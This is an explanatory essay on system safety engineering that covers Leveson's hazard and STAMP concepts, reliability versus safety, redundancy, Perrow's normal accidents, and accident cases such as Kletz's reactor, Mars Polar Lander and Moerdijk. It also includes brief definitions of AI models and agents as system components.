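# Hazards as emergent properties of whole systems, from safety engineering to AI

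## What safety engineers mean by a hazard

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a complex system could do harm, ideally before anyone builds it, and tries to design them out. It developed in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and spread to aircraft and spacecraft. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), it aims to prevent the accidents that engineers can foresee and to limit the effects of those they cannot. The losses it deals with include death, injury, property damage, mission failure and environmental damage.

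The tradition rests on the claim that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and nobody can determine it by examining any one part alone. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who worked on safety in MIT's aeronautics department, has developed this claim in the most detail.

### Six terms and a train door

In their handbook on Leveson's method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *system* as a set of components that act together as a whole towards a common goal. A *component*, or part, can be a machine, a program or a person, and it can have components of its own. Leveson (2011) uses the example of an automatic train door in *Engineering a Safer World*. The door, with its motor, sensors and control program, is a component. The train around it, including the driver and the operating rules, is the system.

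The *boundary* separates a system from its surroundings. An analyst has to choose it, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers can influence. The train's doors and brakes are then inside the boundary, while the weather and the passenger who leans on a door are outside it.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as the death or injury of a train passenger. A *hazard* is a system state that, together with worst-case conditions in the surroundings, leads to a loss. "A door is open while the train is moving" is a hazard because a passenger leaning on the door could fall out, even though the open door does no harm when the carriage is empty.

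A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy to avoid a hazard. The analyst writes a first version by negating the hazard, for example "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving". Further constraints apply if that one is violated. If a door does open while the train is moving, something must detect it and limit the harm. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out solutions such as locks and sensors, because an engineer who names one this early may overlook a better one.

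In an office building, the worst thing the same door can do is trap people during a fire, so a sensible constraint is that it opens whenever someone tries to open it. On a moving train, that behaviour produces the hazard. Because a train can also catch fire, its designers have to reconcile keeping the doors shut away from a platform with letting them open anywhere in an emergency. An analyst can't work out these constraints by studying the door alone, and has to start with the surrounding system and reason down to the door.

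Two rules keep a list of hazards useful. First, a hazard must be a state that the system never needs to be in. "The train is moving" is not a hazard, even though a moving train can kill people, because trains have to move. Air traffic control needs to have more than one aircraft in the air, so its hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Second, a hazard must describe the whole system. "The door motor fails" describes only one component. It is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it is likely to miss other causes, such as a driver who releases the doors too early.

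The US defence standard MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard more loosely, as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that ends in death, damage or the like. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, reproduces this definition. Read literally, it covers every aircraft in flight. Leveson objects to such wording because a designer can do nothing about a hazard that is also the machine's purpose. Aviation also uses "hazard" for the mountain ahead, whereas system safety uses it for the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, which a designer can do something about.

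A drawback of the narrower definition is that what counts as a hazard depends on where somebody drew the system's boundary. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of toxic gas, but they don't control the wind or the growth of a town outside the fence, so for them the hazard is the release. A local government that decides where people may build has a wider system and more hazards to manage. Leveson accepts that there is no single correct list of hazards, and says that the people with a stake must agree on one because no tool will produce it. Sometimes an authority decides, as when the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, one of which is a nuclear yield from a weapon involved in an accident. Leveson adds that naming the hazards is usually not difficult and that most mistakes come later in the analysis. That is easy to believe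 for a train door, but less obvious for a product whose uses nobody has listed.

### Safety and reliability

Leveson's first target in her book is the common habit among engineers of trying to make a machine safer by looking for better parts. *Reliability* is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time under given conditions, and a *failure* is a case of not meeting it. Both are defined relative to a specification. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and a loss such as a passenger's death counts regardless of what was specified.

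Something can be reliable and still be unsafe. A train door that has opened at every request for ten years is very reliable, but it can kill passengers if it also opens while the train is moving. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes worked as designed, but that was not enough to prevent the crash. A whole plant can also be reliable but unsafe if it produces chemicals on schedule while poisoning people who live nearby.

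A system can also be unreliable but safe. A train door that often sticks shut at stations is unreliable, but it doesn't let anyone fall onto the track, although it could be dangerous in a fire. Engineers use this principle when they build fail-safe devices, which leave the system in a harmless state when they break down. People can also be unreliable and safe. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances. By Leveson's account, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to the 1979 accident by following their instructions.

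Engineers sometimes have to trade reliability against safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. The best protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

That logic is hard to dispute, but reliability can still matter a great deal in practice, because parts break and people can die as a result. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) describes how commercial aviation has succeeded with a method built on reliability. Engineers trace each hazard to particular components and give every component a reliability target, so that the aircraft as a whole meets the regulator's limit on failures. She attributes this success to slowly changing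 designs, which let the industry learn from one accident before the next design arrives. She objects to using the same method on novel designs full of software, where accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. In one such accident in England, a computer held a cooling valve where it was and a chemical reactor overheated.

### Accidents as chains of events

Trust in reliable parts goes with a view of accidents as chains of events, each directly causing the next. Leveson and Thomas illustrate it with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and the fragments injure workers or wreck equipment. Breaking any link prevents the injury, so engineers can coat the metal against moisture, thicken the wall, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen to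 catch the fragments. Leveson agrees that this approach works well for simple physical cases like this one.

She objects that the chain leaves out factors that could decide whether anyone gets hurt. For example, managers under financial pressure might never get round to lowering the operating pressure, or a change to the plant might have people working beside the tank. Investigators also have to choose where the chain begins. Working backwards, some stop at the first event that somebody could have corrected, some where the information runs out, and some at a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone important.

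The DC-10 airliner is her most damaging example. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and the pilot was able to land only because he had taught himself to control the aircraft with the engines alone. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. Treating the first accident as a chain of events did not require anyone to stop at the baggage handler, and a manufacturer has its own reasons for preferring that explanation, but it made the choice to stop there look like a finding.

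Investigators who agree on the events can still disagree about how one led to another. Before an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked for clearance to use the Rozo approach and then typed "R" into the flight computer. R was the code for a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists seven explanations for that keystroke, from a pilot in a hurry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each accounts for the sequence of events but suggests a different repair.

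### Three older methods of analysis

In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts with one unwanted event and works backwards, using AND and OR to join the failures that could produce it into a tree. If the analyst can assign a probability to each basic failure, the tree also gives a probability for the unwanted event. For a door that opens in motion, one branch might be "the lock is broken AND the motor receives a false signal".

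*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the system's components and the ways each can fail, then determines how each failure would affect the system. For the train, the analyst would list "door motor runs without a command" and trace the consequences.

*HAZOP*, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. A team starts with a description of how a plant should run, looks for possible deviations, such as too much flow in a pipe or none, and lists their causes and consequences. A deviation need not involve a broken part, but the team has to assume that the plant would be safe if it ran as intended.

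Leveson and Thomas argue that all three methods depend on taking a system apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. This works for finding an aircraft's weight. It works for other properties only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and engineers can study their interactions one pair of parts at a time. Using probabilities also requires assuming that failures occur at random, which fits corroding metal better than people or programming mistakes.

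One of their cases concerns an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. That alone shows only that the estimate was bad. The failure to clear the smoke is better evidence for their argument. The aircraft had fans and valves for this purpose, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. Studying the batteries and the smoke system separately would have missed this connection.

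### Where the tradition came from

After the Second World War, the nuclear, civil aviation, chemical and defence industries each developed their own approach to safety. The defence industry's approach was system safety. According to Leveson's white paper, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 lives between 1952 and 1966, and it blamed most of the accidents on pilots. It could not explain accidents with its intercontinental missiles that way, because they had no pilots. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four of them had blown up in their silos.

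An Air Force manual describes a silo whose lift had counterweights designed only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower the missile, still full of fuel, if they didn't fire it. On the first attempt to lower one, the missile fell the last five feet, and the accident widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100.

Aircraft builders had until then relied on an approach they called fly-fix-fly, in which they flew the machine, found out why it crashed, corrected the fault and flew again. Engineers could not rely on this approach with nuclear warheads, because even one crash was unacceptable. The Air Force issued a system safety specification in 1962, the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract, and in 1969 the first version of MIL-STD-882 made such programmes compulsory for everything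 the Department of Defense bought. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. These engineers added the practice of searching for hazards from the earliest design stage, across the whole system rather than one subsystem at a time.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable where parts interact in complex ways and disturbances spread quickly. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson consider this conclusion too pessimistic.

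Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) widened the system further. Rasmussen had begun by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and studying accident records led him to psychology, then management, then law. He came to treat safety as a single control problem that extends from legislators through companies and managers down to the worker at the machine, and he described how everyday pressure for efficiency moves all of them towards an accident.

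Leveson came to safety engineering by chance. In her first week on a computer science faculty, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned to ask about "software safety" on a torpedo, having already tried several of her colleagues. Around 2000, after some twenty years of watching engineers work hard at safety analyses that seemed to prevent few accidents, she decided that the foundations of those analyses were wrong. In a 2004 paper, she proposed replacing the chain-of-events model with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents by inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. Her later book developed the model into methods for design, accident investigation and daily operations. In its preface, she reports that the new approach is more effective, less expensive and easier to use than the older techniques, but she is judging her own invention, so the claim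 needs support from other people's tests.

### Terms for AI

These engineers all had in mind parts that somebody had specified. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. People in AI call the trained program a *model*, which is unrelated to accident models such as STAMP. Some models do one job, such as spotting obstacles in images from a train's front camera. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

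Leveson points out that there can be no failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is then acceptable. If so, a model without a specification cannot fail and nobody can calculate its reliability, which is a problem for methods that start from a list of failures. Identifying a hazard seems to depend less on a component's specification. An open door on a moving train is a hazard whether a relay or a trained model controls the door, so system safety might suit learned components better than the older methods do. But an analyst cannot name a hazard without a system that has a purpose and a boundary, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which systems it will be part of.

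## How accidents happen when every part works

Leveson's clearest example of an accident in which no part broke is the overheated reactor in England. It comes from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, who described it in a newsletter for the company's engineers, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981). His account includes details that complicate hers.

### The batch reactor

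A batch reactor makes one load of a chemical at a time. In this plant, a catalyst started a reaction that gave off heat, and a water-cooled condenser removed the heat. A computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and water. Its programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. This rule looks cautious because a program that changes nothing can't make the situation worse with a wrong move.

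One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The operators went to look for the cause. By the time they found that the oil level was normal, the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had opened and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

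Nearly every part worked correctly. The program followed its requirements, the water controls stayed where the program had left them, the relief valve opened under excess pressure, and the operators responded to the alarm. Leveson concludes that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss.

Her account leaves out one exception, the oil signal. According to Kletz, it was false, so something in the gauge or its wiring had presumably failed. Her conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because the program froze the controls on any fault, and a true signal at the same moment would have had the same result. A better gauge would have made the accident less likely, but any other fault just after the catalyst went in would still have endangered the reactor.

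Kletz also reports that a team had already studied the plant with a method like HAZOP. The team had treated the computer as a "black box", expecting it to do what they wanted without finding out how it worked. He thought they should have asked how the program would respond to every deviation, such as too little flow or a lost signal, at every stage of a batch, because the right response during start-up may be wrong an hour later. In his view, an older method could have caught the flaw if the team had applied it to the program and the plant together. That weakens the case for a new method but supports the claim that nobody could have found the flaw by checking the parts one at a time.

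NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is Leveson's other standard case. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the software was supposed to turn off the descent engines when a leg sensor signalled touchdown. Investigators believe the sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software then shut down the engines about 130 feet up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this is an inference, and the investigators told Congress, in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, that they could not rule out other causes. Leveson counts the software as working because it met its written requirement, although it did not do what its designers wanted. Engineers at the Jet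 Propulsion Laboratory had put a premature touchdown signal into a fault tree before the landing, but the description of the software they received gave them no reason to worry.

### What an engineer can say about a valve

Leveson uses a valve to make the general argument. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and state its reliability, for example that it closes on command 9,999 times in 10,000 with clean water at a certain pressure. But Leveson calls a claim about the valve's safety meaningless without information about the plant around it, much as the constraints on the automatic door depended on the train.

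The relief valve in Kletz's accident is hard to judge even when the whole plant is considered. Its opening presumably kept the reactor from bursting, but it also let the chemicals out. Whether that was better than a burst depends on what was in the reactor and who was downwind.

Calling a valve's safety "meaningless" out of context goes a little too far, since a valve that shatters at its rated pressure is a bad choice almost anywhere. Reliability also depends on circumstances, and a figure measured in clean water is little use for predicting how the valve will perform in acid. But a manufacturer can print the conditions for a reliability figure on a data sheet without knowing who will buy the valve, while judging the valve's safety requires knowing what the other parts of the plant do.

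### What "emergent" means here

In the reactor, each part has a specification, and the whole system has a safety constraint. Engineers can safely reason part by part if the constraint holds whenever every part meets its specification. For engineers, safety is emergent if the system violates its constraint in even one situation where every part meets its specification.

The reactor program's specification was "on any fault, freeze the controls and sound the alarm", and the water valve's was "hold the commanded position". The plant's constraint was "while the reaction is running, the cooling water must carry off its heat". If a fault occurs when the catalyst is in and the water is low, both parts can meet their specifications while the plant violates its constraint. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves a similar result for AI agents: two agents that cannot reach a forbidden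 goal separately can reach it by combining their capabilities.

*Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (2016) defines the idea for properties in general. A property P is *compositional* if some function F gives its value for the whole from its values for the parts:

P(whole) = F(P(part 1), P(part 2), …, P(part n))

A property of a system is compositional if some function F gives its value from the values of the same property in the parts, and emergent if no such function exists. Mass is compositional, and F is addition. The resonance frequency of a circuit made from a resistor, a coil and a capacitor is emergent, because none of the three has a resonance frequency of its own. An engineer can still calculate the frequency of a simple circuit from the coil's inductance L and the capacitor's capacitance C, as 1/(2π√(LC)).

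Safety is emergent in the same modest sense. The parts have no safety of their own to add up, but an engineer may still be able to predict the safety of the whole from other facts about the parts and how they connect. Anyone with the reactor's program, its piping diagram and some knowledge of the chemistry could have predicted the overheating.

Some philosophers use "emergent" in a much stronger sense. Gavan Lintern notes that they often hold that an emergent property cannot be reduced to the properties underneath it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who works on proving that critical software is correct, is sceptical. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he suspects that the concept is "more glitter than substance" and that people call a property emergent until somebody explains it. Traffic jams look emergent in a model where each car travels at its preferred speed. Once the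 model includes the rule that fast cars cannot overtake slow ones in heavy traffic and must brake, the jams follow from what individual cars do.

Leveson's 2004 paper describes the levels of a complex system as having "emergent or irreducible properties". This wording can confuse readers, because none of the accidents she describes depends on irreducibility. Her argument requires only that safety depend partly on how the parts connect, which someone examining a single part won't see.

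*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes emergence in a way that suits engineers better. A property is emergent if it has a short description for the whole system and an unwieldy one in terms of its components. "Collision", for example, is easy to define for a car but has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator alone.

A carmaker still has to give the teams who build those parts something to aim at. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, looked for ways to divide a safety goal among subsystems. As Rushby summarises their approach, the engineers choose a local goal for each component so that all the local goals together are equivalent to the system goal, and they allow for an unknown remainder, X:

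system goal = goal 1 AND goal 2 AND … AND goal n AND X

The engineers then try to make X as small as possible. For a car, the braking team's goal might be "stop within 40 metres when commanded". X would include whatever the local goals don't cover, such as what happens when two programs send the brakes conflicting commands.

Black and Koopman tested dividing safety goals among subsystems on a partly automated vehicle, monitoring both the system goals and the subsystem goals while it ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system goals but missed others, so meeting every subsystem goal did not guarantee meeting the system goals. Monitoring at both levels also exposed errors that a human tester might have missed. The experiment suggests that dividing up a safety goal is useful but incomplete. Rushby objects that joining goals with AND is too simple a model of how components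 behave when they interact.

### Contracts between parts

Safety may depend on what surrounds the valve, but the valve's makers can write down what they assume about those surroundings. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of ways to argue that a system is safe, accepts that safety emerges from a system and its environment. It adds that engineers can restate the system's safety as a combination of component properties once they have divided the system into parts.

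In *contract-based design*, each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its environment and a guarantee of what it will deliver if the assumption holds. Rushby (2011) explains the reasoning in *Composing Safe Systems*. Suppose engineers prove that component A guarantees p if its environment provides q, and that component B guarantees q if its environment provides p. When they connect A and B, each becomes the other's environment, and under certain technical conditions they can conclude, without analysing the combined system from scratch, that the pair delivers both p and q.

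Comparing the components' contracts would have revealed the flaw in Kletz's plant before anyone built it. The reactor vessel's contract might guarantee a temperature below the danger point, provided that the water reaches a certain flow within a minute of the catalyst going in. The program's contract would not guarantee that flow, because the program could hold it at any level.

This works only if somebody writes the right contracts. Engineers often develop components without knowing what others will connect to them, and Rushby says their assumptions and guarantees would fit only through good luck or "unusual prescience". He also describes how the reasoning can go wrong even when every proof is correct. Engineers may verify that A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When they connect all three, something C does, perhaps when it breaks down, can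 disturb the exchange between A and B. The system can also violate a property that nobody thought to verify.

Contracts also require control over how components can affect each other. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby requires that components have no path to each other outside the known interfaces, even when something is faulty or malicious. Aircraft designers come close to this inside a computer through *partitioning*, which stops one program from writing into another's memory or taking over the processor. They can't partition the physical aircraft as thoroughly. Rushby gives the example of Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks had no designed connection, but in 2000 debris from a burst tyre led to the rupture of a tank. The battery that disabled an airliner's smoke valves is a similar case.

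For these reasons, the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. In 2011, Rushby considered guaranteeing safety from components alone generally infeasible and proposed it as a research goal. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021), which further develops the mathematics of contracts, offers a way to control the effects of emergent behaviour but does not claim to eliminate it. Contracts restore part-by-part reasoning, but someone must first examine the whole system to determine what they should contain.

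Software can help with that search. Rushby used a program called a model checker on a *self-checking pair*, a common safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. The pair fails if both processors break and produce the same wrong answer. The model checker searched for other ways the pair could deliver a wrong result, and Rushby added an assumption to exclude each one until none remained. He ended with four assumptions, one of which excluded a case where both processors work perfectly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to produce the same answer. Having the pair compare inputs as well as answers would remove this problem. It would not catch a wrong input that both processors receive, because their inputs and answers would still match.

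### Why a second channel may not help

The usual protection against a part breaking is *redundancy*, which means adding a second part that can do the same job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has two temperature channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and that either one can shut the reactor down. Each channel fails once in 1,000 *demands*, which are occasions when the reactor gets too hot and needs shutting down.

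If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors on the same afternoon. Shared causes then disable both channels in 1/10 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in 10,000. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they hardly affect the total. The second channel therefore makes the plant about ten times safer, rather than the 1,000 times calculated for independent failures.

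In another version of the plant, both channels follow a specification to ignore the temperature for a minute after the catalyst goes in, because readings are erratic then. Once in 1,000 demands, the reactor runs away during that minute. Both channels ignore the temperature, as specified, so the second channel adds no protection.

| What the two channels have in common | Reactor not shut down | With ten demands a year |
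|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 demands | once in 100,000 years |
| A tenth of their failures | about 1 in 10,000 | about once in 1,000 years |
| A flawed specification | about 1 in 1,000 | about once in 100 years |

A third channel would improve the figure in the first row to one in a billion. It would barely change the second row if the shared cause disabled all three channels, and it would not make the flawed specification any less dangerous.

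Reliability engineers include shared causes in their calculations, so their methods can handle the middle row. The flawed specification is harder to account for because, by the usual definition, a channel has not failed if it ignores the temperature when its specification requires it to. An engineer could test each channel against its specification for years and correctly report one failure in 1,000 demands without finding any sign of the danger.

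Companies sometimes have separate teams write the programs for the two channels, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. This can't correct a mistake in the specification both teams follow, and it requires more software to manage the two versions. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. The example shows that a backup adds interactions of its own, though one aircraft can't show that redundancy is a bad idea in general.

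### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow argued more broadly that some systems keep producing accidents like these because of two properties. A system has high *interactive complexity* if its parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. On an assembly line, by contrast, a stoppage holds up the next station and everyone can see why. A system has *tight coupling* if a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it. Steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and there are few substitutes for a missing part or person.

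The two properties can occur separately. In Perrow's scheme, a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures can combine in unexpected ways and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or *system accident*. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inevitable in this kind of system, even if they are rare.

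Kletz's reactor fits the description well. Only one rule in a program connected the gearbox gauge to the cooling water, and the reaction kept heating up while the operators checked the oil.

Leveson borrowed the term "system accident" from Perrow but changed its meaning. She uses it for accidents that arise from interactions between parts rather than from parts failing, and she classifies multiple and cascading failures as component failures. Perrow's accidents typically begin with two or more failures. The Three Mile Island accident, which prompted his theory, involved pumps that stopped and a valve that stuck open. His evidence therefore supports the claim that interactions matter, but much of it comes from accidents in which parts failed.

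The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that neither complexity nor coupling can be measured well. Without agreed criteria, anyone can decide after an accident that a plant must have been complex and tightly coupled. Perrow admitted that he had placed industries on his chart by his own judgement. Hopkins also thinks that poor management explains Three Mile Island better than complexity and coupling do. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant eighteen months earlier, but warnings about it never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

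Perrow answered the point about management by agreeing that there was incompetence and weak regulation at Three Mile Island, but he argued that both should be expected everywhere, so they can't explain why this plant had the accident. This is a fair reply, but it makes the measurement problem worse. If every organisation is badly managed to some extent, complexity and coupling have to explain which ones have accidents, and that requires a way to measure both.

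Perrow's theory is weak as a forecast of which industries will have disasters, but its defenders can rightly say that it is still useful as design advice. Rushby uses Perrow's ideas this way, as two things for a designer to reduce. Even without a scale, it is clear that a nuclear plant has less slack than a university, and an engineer who compares two designs for the same plant can often tell which has more connections between its parts. In Kletz's plant, the designers could have cut the link between the gearbox alarm and the cooling water, or brought the water to full flow before adding the catalyst, and neither change would have required measuring complexity.

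## Control loops and wrong beliefs about the system

STAMP explains an accident by identifying which safety constraint the system violated and why nothing enforced it. The designers of Kletz's reactor did not enforce the constraint that cooling water must reach full flow before the catalyst enters. Leveson's 2004 paper turns this constraint into a rule for the program, which must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The rule also needs a minimum flow, because an open valve can still let through too little water.

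A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints. In STAMP, an accident can result from a broken part, but also from a controller that gives a dangerous command while working as its designers or managers intended.

### One control loop

According to Leveson, every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to find out the process's state, and a model of the process. She takes this list from Ross Ashby's 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A thermostat has a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a model with only one or two variables, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger model.

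A control loop meets these needs. The controller uses a decision rule and its model to choose a command, or *control action*. An *actuator* carries out the command, and a *sensor* measures the result and sends the measurement back to the controller as *feedback*. The automatic train door has all of these parts, and each can fail in a different way.

| Part of the loop | On the train | Example of a problem |
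|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Open if the train is standing at a platform | The rule makes no exception for a fire between stations |
| Process model | Stored values for the train's speed and position | The stored speed is zero while the train is rolling |
| Control action | "Open" or "close" | The command comes too early |
| Actuator | Door motor | The motor jams |
| Controlled process | The door and the people using it | A bag holds the door open |
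| Sensor | Speed sensor | Ice blocks the sensor |
| Feedback | Signal from the sensor to the program | The signal arrives two seconds late |

The *process model* is what the controller believes about the current state of the process. In a program it consists of stored values, and in a person it is usually called a mental model. It also includes assumptions about how the process behaves, such as how quickly a train stops after braking. A controller with a good decision rule can still give a dangerous command if its beliefs about the current state or its assumptions about behavior are wrong.

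Leveson argues that accidents, especially those without a broken part, most often happen because a process model no longer matches the process. She supports this with cases but gives no count. Mars Polar Lander's program had a sensible rule to shut down the engines after touchdown, but its process model was apparently wrong about whether the lander had touched down. In another case, an aircraft's computer had not registered the landing and overrode the pilots' attempts to brake. An engineer who knows that the process model was wrong has a better idea of what to repair than one who hears only that "the software failed", because the error must have come from the original assumptions, the feedback or the way the program handled that feedback.

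Feedback can mislead even when it arrives promptly. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the guidance unit sent an error message, and the steering program used the message as flight data. Delays matter too. An aircraft's collision warning system calculates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time. The system's actuator is the pilot, who takes time to respond and may not respond at all.

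Leveson uses Richard Cook's work to explain why such mismatches became more common. Mechanical controls gave operators a lot of feedback that nobody had to design. The flicker of a gauge needle in a train's cab showed that the engine valves were moving and that the gauge was connected. With electrical controls, and later with computers, operators see only what a designer decided to show them, so they probably have no display for a situation the designer did not foresee.

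Someone who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the automation as well as the process it controls. As an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the co-pilot would do the same, but the co-pilot left his on. The aircraft therefore entered a mode that did not hold its airspeed as the pilot expected, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

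The Bangalore crew also shows how two controllers of the same process can interfere with each other. Jacques Leplat, who studied accidents in the steel industry, found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where people's work overlapped, although these areas accounted for little of the total activity. Two controllers can also neglect a task because each expects the other to do it. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

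### From the train door to the legislature

The train driver supervises the door program, managers write the driver's rules, and a regulator inspects the company. In STAMP, each of these relationships is another control loop. The *control structure* is the whole hierarchy of controllers, control actions and feedback, from the physical process up to managers, regulators and legislators. Laws, budgets and work instructions pass down the hierarchy, and reports, audits and news of accidents pass up.

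Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) connects the control loop to three management terms. A controller's *responsibility* is the set of constraints it must enforce, and its *authority* is the set of control actions it can take. *Accountability* depends at least partly on feedback that shows others whether the controller has done its job. A safety manager who must review every change to a plant but cannot stop one has responsibility without enough authority.

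Rasmussen's model covered only a system's operation and kept a chain of events at its lowest level. Leveson uses control loops throughout and adds a second hierarchy for development. The two hierarchies have to exchange information because designers make assumptions about how people will use their products. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began fitting pacemakers in children, and somebody had to check whether the original safety analysis still applied.

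The upper loops are also slower. A sensor can report a fault in milliseconds, but a new safety standard can take years. By then, engineers may be using a different technology. One remedy is to let people at lower levels make more of the decisions.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

In her 2026 paper, Leveson applies the model to an explosion on 3 June 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. She draws on her longer *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which relies on the Dutch Safety Board's accident report. *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is her method for investigating accidents with STAMP.

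A CAST analyst first identifies the hazards, the constraints and the control structure that was supposed to enforce them. For Moerdijk, one constraint was that runaway reactions must not happen. The analyst then works upwards from the physical process, asking what each controller was responsible for, which *unsafe control actions* it took and why those actions seemed right to the controller at the time. An unsafe control action is a command that led to a hazard because the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or applied it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks at influences on the whole structure, such as safety culture and changes over the years, and recommends repairs.

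At Moerdijk, operators were restarting two reactors after replacing the catalyst pellets. They warmed the reactors by pumping heated ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the pellets, with nitrogen gas to help spread it. The liquid had to wet all the pellets because it also carried heat away. But the nitrogen flow was too low, and in the last hour the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero. Some pellets stayed dry, and there the ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst and produced heat that could not escape. The hot spots started another reaction, with copper oxide, which gave off gas.

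At 22:16 the liquid in a vessel beside the reactor rose too high. A protection device closed the pipe to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. At about 22:47 the pressure began to climb. It went from its normal 7 bar to more than 93 bar in under two minutes, too fast for the relief valves. The reactor exploded, and the vessel beside it exploded 20 seconds later. The explosions threw debris as far as 800 metres and injured two workers.

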